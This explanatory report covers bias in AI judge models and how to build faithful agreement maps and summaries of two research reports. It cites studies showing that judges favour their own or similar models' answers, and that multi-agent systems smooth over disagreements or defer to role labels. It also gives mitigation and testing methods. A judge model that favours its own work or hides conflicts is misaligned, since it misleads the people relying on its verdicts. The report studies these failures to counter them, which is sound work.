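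The same judges did badly on questions they had got wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answer with a right one, it chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time in general knowledge. This may be strong self-preference, or the judge may choose wrong answers from any writer when it cannot solve the problem itself.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies with an added control. Whenever the judge's answer was worse than its rival's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. Only the extra votes for the judge's own answer count as self-preference. Four of their results show how much the control matters:

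| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

On average, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained, and in 44% of the experiments it disappeared or reversed. Results varied widely, though, and reversals such as GPT-4's lowered the average. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its apparent bias in maths, although that result is based on only 20 questions. Larger models generally kept more of their apparent bias than smaller ones.

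Qwen2.5-72B voted for other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, and these errors matter when choosing a judge, whatever their cause. Hiding the writers' names would not prevent them, but using a judge that can produce the correct answer or look it up would.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Research reports contain many judgements that no answer key covers. Self-preference in such judgements can be measured by comparing answers of about equal quality, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted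 how often the model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models.

The models differed in whether they favoured their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of +23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points. A model that judges its own report may therefore underrate it.

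These figures may partly reflect a judge's general preferences rather than favouritism towards its own writing. The baseline mainly corrects for how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still score above the baseline, even if it rated anyone else's bullet points just as highly. The two scoring models may also have preferences. On deliberately close cases, they agreed with human judgements 80% of the time about whether a pair was equal.

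Another solution is to keep the writer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from all four to 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. An obvious measure of bias is how much more a judge supports its own family than the other three. But that measure mostly reflects the quality of the writers, and its correlation with their ability was 0.95. Comparing the support that one family receives from different judges removes this problem:

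| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |

Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally, but the obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral because Qwen writes better answers. This bias remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length and style, and when they added the verdicts of two human annotators who did not know which model wrote each answer.

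The true preference may be larger than the average of 6.7 points, because the judges reversed their verdict in 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and those pairs counted as ties. The preference was 21 points among the consistent pairs, but those pairs may not be typical. All four families date from 2024, and newer judges are much less sensitive to order.

### Favouring models that make the same mistakes

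A judge from a third company avoids self-preference and family preference but may still resemble one of the writers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. If each is right on half of a set of questions with ten options, they agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 9 = 27.8% of the questions. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.278) / 0.722, or about 0.45. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

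Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge marked models more leniently if they were similar to it. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as right 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

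A judge can favour one writer even without a bias toward a particular model family, because it will mark a writer's mistake as right if it shares that mistake. For example, if the judge and report A's writer both treat a bus battery as lasting as long as the bus, the judge will favour report A on that point even if it cannot tell who wrote the report.

It can be hard to predict which writers a judge will favour. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's image captions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other's captions, although they come from different companies. Image captions are very different from research reports, but the result is another reason not to assume that a judge is independent just because it comes from a different developer.

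### What causes the preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with an added control, and their results weaken this evidence. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted more often for other models' inferior summaries than for their own. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and each test had fewer than 200 of them.

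Changing the text gives better evidence. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognising it correlated with preferring it (0.63). Replacing just two words in that answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and to choose it. The same changes had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality does not explain the result.

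Mahbub and Feng then removed the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With both answers in its own style, the judge chose the one it agreed with, which was its own. The preference therefore comes partly from wording and partly from agreement with the content.

A judge may also favour familiar wording without recognising the author. A language model assigns a probability to each word it reads, with higher probabilities for text that resembles its own output. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave words in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave words in answers from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good writing may be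 both easier to predict and more deserving of a high score.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own wording from the test by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections, and most gave their own higher scores. The difference between scores for their own and others' selections was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores.

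They see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices and still did not favour it. But the test removed the familiar wording that Awuni and colleagues measured, so the result still fits the idea that wording matters.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labelled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for those labelled as another model's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both.

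The effect also appeared with 90 full-length research proposals, which are closer to research reports. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Lukassen and colleagues found that a famous model's name did not sway 2026 judges, so telling a judge that a text is its own may affect scores more than showing it a famous model's name.

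### A crossed test for two report writers

The method of Awuni and colleagues also works with only two writers. In an invented test, three judges compare the same 200 pairs of reports in both orders, with the writers' names removed. A judge from A's family prefers A's report in 62% of cases, a judge from B's family in 48% and a judge from a third developer in 54%. Measured against the outsider:

A's family judge: 62 − 54 = +8 points, a lean towards A

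B's family judge: 48 − 54 = −6 points, a lean towards B

The outside judge also prefers A more often than not, so A may be the better writer. Without the other two judges, the 62% would look like a bias of 12 percentage points over an even split.

The choice of outsider affects how the 14-point gap between the two family judges divides into 8 and 6, but not the gap itself. If careful human readers preferred A in 58% of cases, the two leans would be 4 and 10 points instead, and the outsider would lean towards B by 4. The +8 is also uncertain because of the sample size. If A's family judge and the outsider disagree on 30% of the 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, so the true lean could be close to zero.

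Real outsiders can be further from neutral than the writers' own families. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge medical advice by deciding whether each answer met a list of separate criteria. They compared each judge's scores with those from a majority vote of five judges and adjusted for how lenient the judge was in general. For a comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, their figures give these leans, in points out of 100:

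| Judge | Error on GPT-5's answers | Error on Claude's answers | Resulting lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | +2.0 | 2.6 towards GPT-5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 | 0.4 towards GPT-5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −3.3 | −0.1 | 3.2 towards Claude |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | +0.3 | 7.8 towards Claude |

Gemma has no connection to either company, yet its lean was three times as large as GPT-5's lean towards itself. The majority vote is an imperfect standard, since it included Claude, Llama and Gemma but not GPT-5. Still, a likely reason for Gemma's lean is that it is a weaker judge and missed strengths in GPT-5's answers, so a judge from a third developer needs to be accurate as well as unrelated.

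A judge can favour its own answers without favouring those of other models from the same developer. In the same figures, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points but underrated those of GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, by 1.5.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy deals with some of the causes and leaves others untouched:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from a third developer | Self-preference and family preference | Mistakes shared with one writer, and the judge's own errors |
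| Hidden authorship | The effect of labels such as "your own" | Familiar wording and shared beliefs |
| Rewording | Clues in the choice of words | Shared beliefs, and a risk of changing the meaning |
| Claim-level labels | Favouritism towards a whole report | A weaker preference on single points |
| Human reference labels | Reliance on what the judge believes | Cost, and disagreement between people |

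Hiding authorship from the judge takes almost no effort and should be standard. Writers' names should be removed from the reports, the file names and the judge's instructions, along with phrases that reveal authorship, such as "your earlier report".

A model other than the judge should reword both reports in the same way. If the judge restates the claims, both reports end up in its style, as in the paraphrasing test that backfired. The step that splits the reports into claims already rewords their content, so giving that step to an unrelated model adds no work.

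The best evidence on claim-level labels comes from Pombal and colleagues. Judging criteria one at a time produced much less self-preference than comparing two answers directly, but did not remove it. On simple criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas", GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.5 times as often as those of unrelated models, a difference that could be due to chance. On code, the ratio was 20. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the code criteria correctly, so these mistakes were rare. They may have happened because GPT-5 missed the same errors when it wrote the code, rather than because it favoured its own work.

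Yang and colleagues tried something similar. They had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then counted which answer won on more of them. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, with most of the gain coming from a 70% reduction in LongCat-Flash-Chat.

Human reference labels help most when a claim has a definite answer, such as the capacity of the depot's grid connection. They are less reliable for matters of taste. When Koyama and colleagues gave judges human-written captions for comparison, GPT-4o's self-preference fell by about half, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by over 40%. People also disagree about taste. The two annotators in *Who Judges Matters* agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

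Asking the judge to reason before it decides does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the added control, found mixed results, with an increase in some Qwen models. Panels are more promising. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and the judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families.

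If one report was written by an Anthropic model and the other by an OpenAI model, a sensible choice is an accurate judge from another developer, which reads the claims with names removed and after a separate model has restated them. If only the two writers' own models are available, both can judge. Verdicts they share are less likely to come from favouritism, since each would tend to favour its own report. The remaining conflicts can stay open until someone checks the sources.

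### Self-preference in an agreement map

These studies measured self-preference in scores, in verdicts on which text is better, or in decisions about whether one text meets a criterion. None measured it in an agreement map, so its size there is unknown.

A judge probably shows less favouritism when it labels a conflict than when it settles one. The label "conflict" doesn't favour either report, so a judge that prefers report A can't help A by using it. The evidence on verdicts applies more directly to settling the conflict, because one side wins.

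A map could still favour one writer in less obvious ways. A judge from A's model family may interpret A's wording more accurately and record more of the claims only A makes. It may treat A's figure as the normal one and describe B's as an exaggeration. If it would make the same claim as A about the grid connection, it may treat B's contrary claim as a minor qualification and label the pair a difference of degree.

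A crossed test can look for these effects too. Three judges, one from each writer's model family and one from neither, would map the same two reports. A person would then compare how many unique claims each judge recorded for each report and how it labelled each pair of claims. In the bus example, a careful reader found 20 claims only in A and 25 only in B. If the judge from A's family listed 20 for A and 18 for B, while the judge from B's family listed 15 for A and 25 for B, each would be overlooking claims in the other family's report. This pattern could occur by chance in one pair of reports, so the test needs many pairs. A person also needs to map at least some of them.

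## Writing a summary that keeps the disagreements visible

A reader may read only a summary, such as Council's cover letter, and not the agreement map behind it. Even if every row of the map is correct, the model that writes the summary can omit a conflict or present one report's claim as a finding of both reports.

### Four misleading lines

Each of these invented lines about the bus reports could accompany a correct map:

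| Error | Misleading line | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Softening a conflict | The depot's grid connection may need attention. | The reports conflict on the grid connection. According to A, it can charge the whole fleet. According to B, the depot needs a larger one. |
| Presenting a unique claim as shared | The reports warn of delivery times above 18 months. | Only B covers delivery times. Two of the four manufacturers quote more than 18 months. |
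| Adopting one report's framing | Maintenance costs fall by 35%, although A is more cautious. | The estimated saving on maintenance is 20% in A and 35% in B. |
| Hiding incompatible reasons | Both reports recommend ordering the buses in 2027. | Both recommend ordering in 2027, but A assumes that the present grid connection is large enough, and B assumes that the city enlarges it first. |

The last error is the hardest to spot because the line is true. The two reports make the same recommendation, so the map correctly labels it an agreement, but their conflict about the grid connection is in another row. A city that read only the recommendation might order the buses without enlarging the connection, which report B does not support. The summary therefore has to mention both rows together.

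### Why models smooth over disagreement

Language models can make conflicting sources look more coherent than they are. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a draft that presented two competing theories as complementary. It recommends asking the model which papers contradict each other and why the disagreement matters.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of differing historical accounts, also found that an instruction to preserve conflicts produced summaries that attributed claims and kept disagreements better than a standard prompt did. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, the summary should report both figures, since an average would misrepresent both sources.

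The same study warns against false balance when the evidence clearly favours one side. If the judge has opened the sources and found that report A's 4 MW figure is for another depot, the summary should state that rather than present 4 MW and 2 MW as equally credible.

In products with three or more writers, one writer can also be outnumbered. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. Every model's summaries represented people less well if they considered their own opinion a minority view.

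One remedy is to decide what the summary will say before writing it. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. A model first recorded each critic's opinion of aspects such as plot and pacing. An algorithm then combined the opinions, and a language model put the result into words. The results were consistently good across models. GPT-5 and Qwen-14B also did reasonably well when they had to combine the reviews while writing, but some smaller or differently trained models did much worse.

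An agreement map can serve the same purpose, because it fixes the claims and their labels before the summary is written. But the algorithm itself would not suit research reports. It searches for the compromise that differs least from all the critics' opinions, which makes sense for reviews of a film but not for facts such as the capacity of a grid connection.

Newer models still lose content when they summarise. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The scores don't measure how many conflicts the summaries kept, but they show that a coherent summary can be less faithful.

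The models also followed the order of their sources more closely than people did. If a judge does this with two reports in one prompt, the summary may take on the first report's structure.

### An audit of medical AI teams

The best evidence on how a summary can hide disagreement comes from medicine. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines six systems in which several AI agents discuss a case. In many of these systems, the agents play specialists, and another agent combines their opinions into one answer.

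Zhu and colleagues identified ten recurring failures in the logs of such discussions. They then ran the systems on 14,400 cases from six sets of medical questions, three of which included images. A separate auditor model checked for these failures at fixed points in each discussion without affecting it.

To test the auditor, three medical experts reviewed 400 of its verdicts. They confirmed 152 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 failures among the 200 verdicts in which it had found none. Its rates are therefore approximate, but it rarely missed a failure. Three of the ten failures matter most for summaries:

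| Failure | Share of audited cases | First synthesis step | Second and third rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong majority answer after a correct minority view had appeared | 5.11% | 3.75% | 17% to 19% |
| Overlooking incompatible arguments | 5.48% | 3.39% | 53% and 70% |
| Treating an agent's role as evidence | 28.76% | 35.30% | 63% and 69% |

In one case of the first kind, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the synthesis kept the answer of two other agents, which had read them as normal. The 5.11% covers all audited cases, including those in which no correct minority view appeared, so the risk of losing such a view when there is one must be higher.

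In a case of the second kind, three specialists chose the same answer but used incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The agent that combined their opinions described this conflict as a difference in terminology. A judge could easily make the same mistake with the two bus reports, which recommend 2027 for incompatible reasons.

The third failure is a reason to hide the writers' names from the summarizing model as well as the judge. In one case, two specialists kept the same answer, but the synthesis followed the agent labelled "Radiology".

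The rates rise sharply in later rounds, but further discussion may not cause the failures, because the most disputed cases probably last longest. The first synthesis step most closely resembles a judge reading two finished reports, but its rates don't transfer directly. A medical question has one short answer, while a research report has dozens of claims, each of which the summary could misrepresent.

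### When models see one another's answers

Unlike the medical agents, two separate report writers don't talk to each other. Two studies from late 2026 show how much this can matter.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. An agent stood in for each person, starting from that person's first answer and then discussing the puzzle with the other agents. In the main experiment, the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either chat or reasoning mode.

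In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51.1% of the time. The agents that replaced them did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, but their agreement did not reliably indicate accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, the reasoning agents agreed in 98.7% of groups, and they agreed on a wrong answer in 74.0% of all groups.

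For two separate reports, the most useful part of the study is a control in which the agents worked on the original puzzle without seeing one another's messages:

| Mode | Saw other agents' messages | Groups in full agreement | Agreed on a wrong answer | Share of agreements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | No | 31.0% | 4.7% | 85% |
| Chat | Yes | 87.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| Reasoning | No | 91.0% | 0% | 100% |
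| Reasoning | Yes | 100.0% | 11.7% | 88% |

Agents that worked separately agreed less often, but their agreements were more reliable. This is another reason to keep report writers apart. However, the control tested only copies of a single model on one well-known puzzle.

In the other study, *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026), a hint of agreement was enough to change decisions. The researchers gave 480 workplace cases to groups of four agents running the same model. In one case, a bank must decide whether to allow an unusual $5 million transfer, block it or send it for further review. Each agent first decided alone, then read vague comments that hinted at a wrong decision and decided again. The researchers supplied the comments and attributed them to the other agents, so the agents did not talk to each other.

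All nine models did worse after reading the comments. These are the results for the newest model and the most strongly affected one:

| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when deciding alone | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy after the comments | 61.2% | 29.2% |
| Cases where at least three agents were right alone and at most one was afterwards | 15.4% | 47.3% |
| Accuracy after seeing the others' first decisions | 78.2% | 77.1% |

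Revealing the first decisions reversed most of the decline in these two models, but not in all nine. Llama-3.1-8B fell further, from 59.8% to 56.1%. Sheshanarayana and colleagues point out that the first decisions are also evidence about the case, so correcting a false impression of agreement may not have caused the recovery.

The rates in these two studies don't apply to writers that never see each other's drafts, but the risk returns when a model combines the reports. A vague line in the judge's draft, such as "both reports are broadly positive", could influence its later revisions, much as the comments influenced the agents. It is safer to write each version of the summary from the numbered claims in the map, not from an earlier summary, and to leave both original reports unchanged.

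### How readers respond to agreement

People can also trust agreement too much. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each price, one based on the car's photographs, one on its specifications and one on both. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the two separate ones. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

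| What participants did | Saw only the combined verdict | Also saw the separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice when the separate verdicts agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed correct advice when they disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People accepted more of the advice when they could see agreement, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement changed almost nothing. The participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and agreement between two separate reports usually deserves some extra trust. The weak response to disagreement is more worrying for an agreement map, because the map's main purpose is to make people look again.

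A possible reason is that participants saw nothing on the screen that explained what a disagreement meant. Some participants received explanations, but each one covered only one side. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict itself and what it implies for the reliability of the advice, but they have not tested this.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 people who received advice from one or more AI advisers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered alone, read the advice, and answered again. Three advisers led to more accurate answers than one on the income and dating tasks, but five brought no further benefit.

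With three advisers, a single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a correct answer when the majority was wrong:

| Task | All three advisers agreed | One dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

The dissent also made people less willing to accept a correct majority. On the income task, they switched to the right answer 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 46% when one dissented. Dissent therefore made people rely more on their own judgement but didn't make them consistently better at recognising good advice. When five advisers split three to two, accuracy didn't improve, and confidence fell on two of the three tasks.

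With only two reports, every disagreement is one against one, so a bare list of conflicts may leave readers confused. The summary should list each conflict with the evidence that would settle it, such as the electricity company's contract for the depot.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's correct answer when another AI source confirmed it. Two small studies of repeated answers from one model, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), report that some participants took consistency as a sign of accuracy.

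Two reports can contain the same mistake, so a summary should use "both reports agree" instead of "confirmed" unless someone has checked the claim against a source.

The two larger experiments measured which answers people accepted, not how many sources they opened. Both involved short decisions, so they don't show how someone would use a summary of two long reports.

### Tracing every line back to the map

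The judge or a person can check a finished summary in six steps:

1. Number the rows of the map and put the relevant row numbers after each line of the summary. Remove any line that has no row behind it.
2. Compare the wording with each row's label. "Both reports" requires an agreement, and a unique claim needs the name of its report.
3. List the map's conflicts and confirm that each one appears in the summary with both sides.
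4. Count the agreements, conflicts, differences of degree and unique claims, and put the totals at the top.
5. For each shared conclusion, compare the reasons that the two reports give.
6. Link each line to the relevant passages in both full reports.

A program can count and can find missing row numbers and conflicts. A person or a second model has to compare the wording and the reasons, because a summary sentence like "the grid connection may need attention" can have the right row number and still hide a conflict.

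The links should open the full reports, not just extracts. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people check AI answers about a document. An AI-written explanation made people trust and accept the answers more than the document alone did. For answers that combined several pieces of information, people were slightly less accurate when given explanations or selected passages than when given only the document, though the differences may be due to chance.

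A mark beside each conflict may also help, and is probably more useful than a general warning at the top. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used marks on uncertain words to decide what to check.

Suppose the bus map lists agreements in rows 1 to 14, conflicts in 15 to 18, differences of degree in 19 and 20, claims only in A in 21 to 40 and claims only in B in 41 to 65. The judge writes this invented summary:

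> The two reports largely agree. An electric bus costs about twice as much to buy as a diesel bus and 20% to 35% less to maintain. The national grant, which closes in June 2027, will help pay for the chargers. The reports differ on the depot's grid connection. Electric buses suit the city's routes, although the longest may need some planning.

It reads well, but only the line about the purchase price passes the check:

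| Line | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reports largely agree. | All | Of the 20 pairs, 14 agree, but another 45 claims have no counterpart. |
| Purchase price | 1 | Correct |
| Maintenance | 19 | Two separate estimates look like one range. |
| Grant | 17, 21 | Only A gives the closing date. The reports conflict on whether the grant covers chargers, and the line gives only A's side. |
| Grid connection | 15 | The conflict appears, but neither side's claim does. |
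| Routes | 16 | "Some planning" hides a conflict about whether a bus can complete the longest route on one charge. |
| Missing | 18 | The reports also conflict on whether the workshop needs a higher roof. |

A corrected version could read:

> The reports have 20 pairs of matching claims, of which 14 agree, 4 conflict and 2 differ in degree. Another 20 claims appear only in A and 25 only in B. Both reports put the price of an electric bus at about twice that of a diesel bus (row 1). A estimates a 20% saving on maintenance, and B estimates 35% (row 19). Only A gives a closing date for the national grant, June 2027 (row 21). All four conflicts are still open. A says the grid connection is large enough for the whole fleet, but B says it is too small (row 15). The electricity company can confirm the contract limit. A says a bus can complete the longest route on one charge, but B says it can't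 (row 16). A trial run in winter would settle it. A says the grant covers chargers, but B says it excludes them (row 17). The grant's rules should give the answer. A says the workshop is high enough, but B says it is too low (row 18). Someone can measure it.

The corrected summary is more than twice as long but still covers only 7 of the map's 65 rows. Leaving out most of the agreements does little harm, since the counts show they exist and the reader can look them up. Unique claims need more care, because a single one can change the decision. For example, if the city must replace its oldest buses within a year, the summary should also include the delivery times above 18 months that only B mentions.

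## Testing the judge and deciding what a person checks

People can measure how often a judge model mislabels claims by labeling a set of claim pairs themselves and comparing their labels with the judge's. They can also use the result to decide how much of a map a person should read before relying on it.

### A test on 200 pairs

In an invented test, people go through ten pairs of reports and match the claims by hand, which gives 200 pairs. They label each pair "agree" or "conflict" before they see the judge's labels, so that the judge can't influence them. The judge then labels the same pairs:

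| | People: conflict | People: agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: conflict | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Judge: agree | 15 | 160 | 175 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The judge and the people give the same label to 170 of the 200 pairs, a raw agreement of 85%. But the judge misses 15 of the 25 conflicts, so its recall is 40%. Its precision is also 40%, because 15 of the 25 conflicts it reports are false. A program that labelled every pair "agree" would have a raw agreement of 87.5% and find no conflicts.

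Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The judge and the people each label 87.5% of the pairs "agree" and 12.5% "conflict". If both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would still match often:

expected agreement = 0.875 × 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.781

kappa = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

The program that always answers "agree" does no better than chance, so its kappa is 0.

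Kappa depends on how common conflicts are, so two judges' kappas can be safely compared only if both judges were tested on the same pairs. For example, a judge that catches 85% of conflicts and correctly passes 95% of the other pairs has a kappa of 0.80 if half the pairs conflict, 0.72 if 11% do and 0.38 if 2% do. A test report should therefore also give recall and precision.

Twenty-five conflicts are too few to measure recall precisely. A judge that finds 10 of them could have a true recall anywhere from 23% to 59%. With 100 conflicts, the range would narrow to about 31% to 50%, but if one pair in eight contains a conflict, people would have to label 800 pairs to find that many. Planting conflicts is quicker, but planted conflicts tend to be easier to find.

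People have to match the claims as well as label the pairs. If they label only the pairs that the judge found, the test leaves out every conflict that the judge failed to pair. If a judge pairs 80% of the conflicting claims and labels 85% of those pairs correctly, it finds only 68% of the conflicts.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* tests 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements made in March and April 2026. The judges chose the better of two answers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench uses human experts' preferences as its reference, RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

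On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was between 79% and 85%, but their kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. For every judge, kappa expressed as a percentage was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

Chance explains only part of that gap. If chance agreement is about a third, as the paper assumes for MT-Bench, a raw agreement of 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. The percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them, which probably explains much of the rest. An agreement map could have a similar problem if a tester left out the pairs labelled "undecided", since those are often the hardest.

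A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench scores were so close together that a small difference could change a judge's rank by several places. But the benchmarks also measure different skills. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) created *JudgeBench* because earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a judge shared human preferences. On objective correctness, strong and weak judges are far apart:

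| Judge | Agreement with experts, MT-Bench | Correct, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.29 |

Random guessing would score 50% on JudgeBench. Someone who looked only at MT-Bench might pick GPT-4o over Claude Opus 4.6 to save money and get a judge that often chooses the wrong answer. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so GPT-5.4 in particular might do better in normal use. Newer models have since appeared. JudgeBench's task is more like settling a conflict than labelling one, and its answers are much shorter than research reports.

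A judge can also be consistent and still biased, so running it several times shows whether its verdicts are stable but not whether they are right. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompts, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. But its verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers swapped places. For Claude Opus 4.6, those rates were 4% and 2%.

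The paper recommends five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, next to raw agreement.
2. Swap the order of the texts and measure position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with the model's randomness setting at zero and stored answers switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
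5. If the judge's reliability is above 0.95, confirm that the first text's share of wins is within 10 points of 50% before calling the judge reliable.

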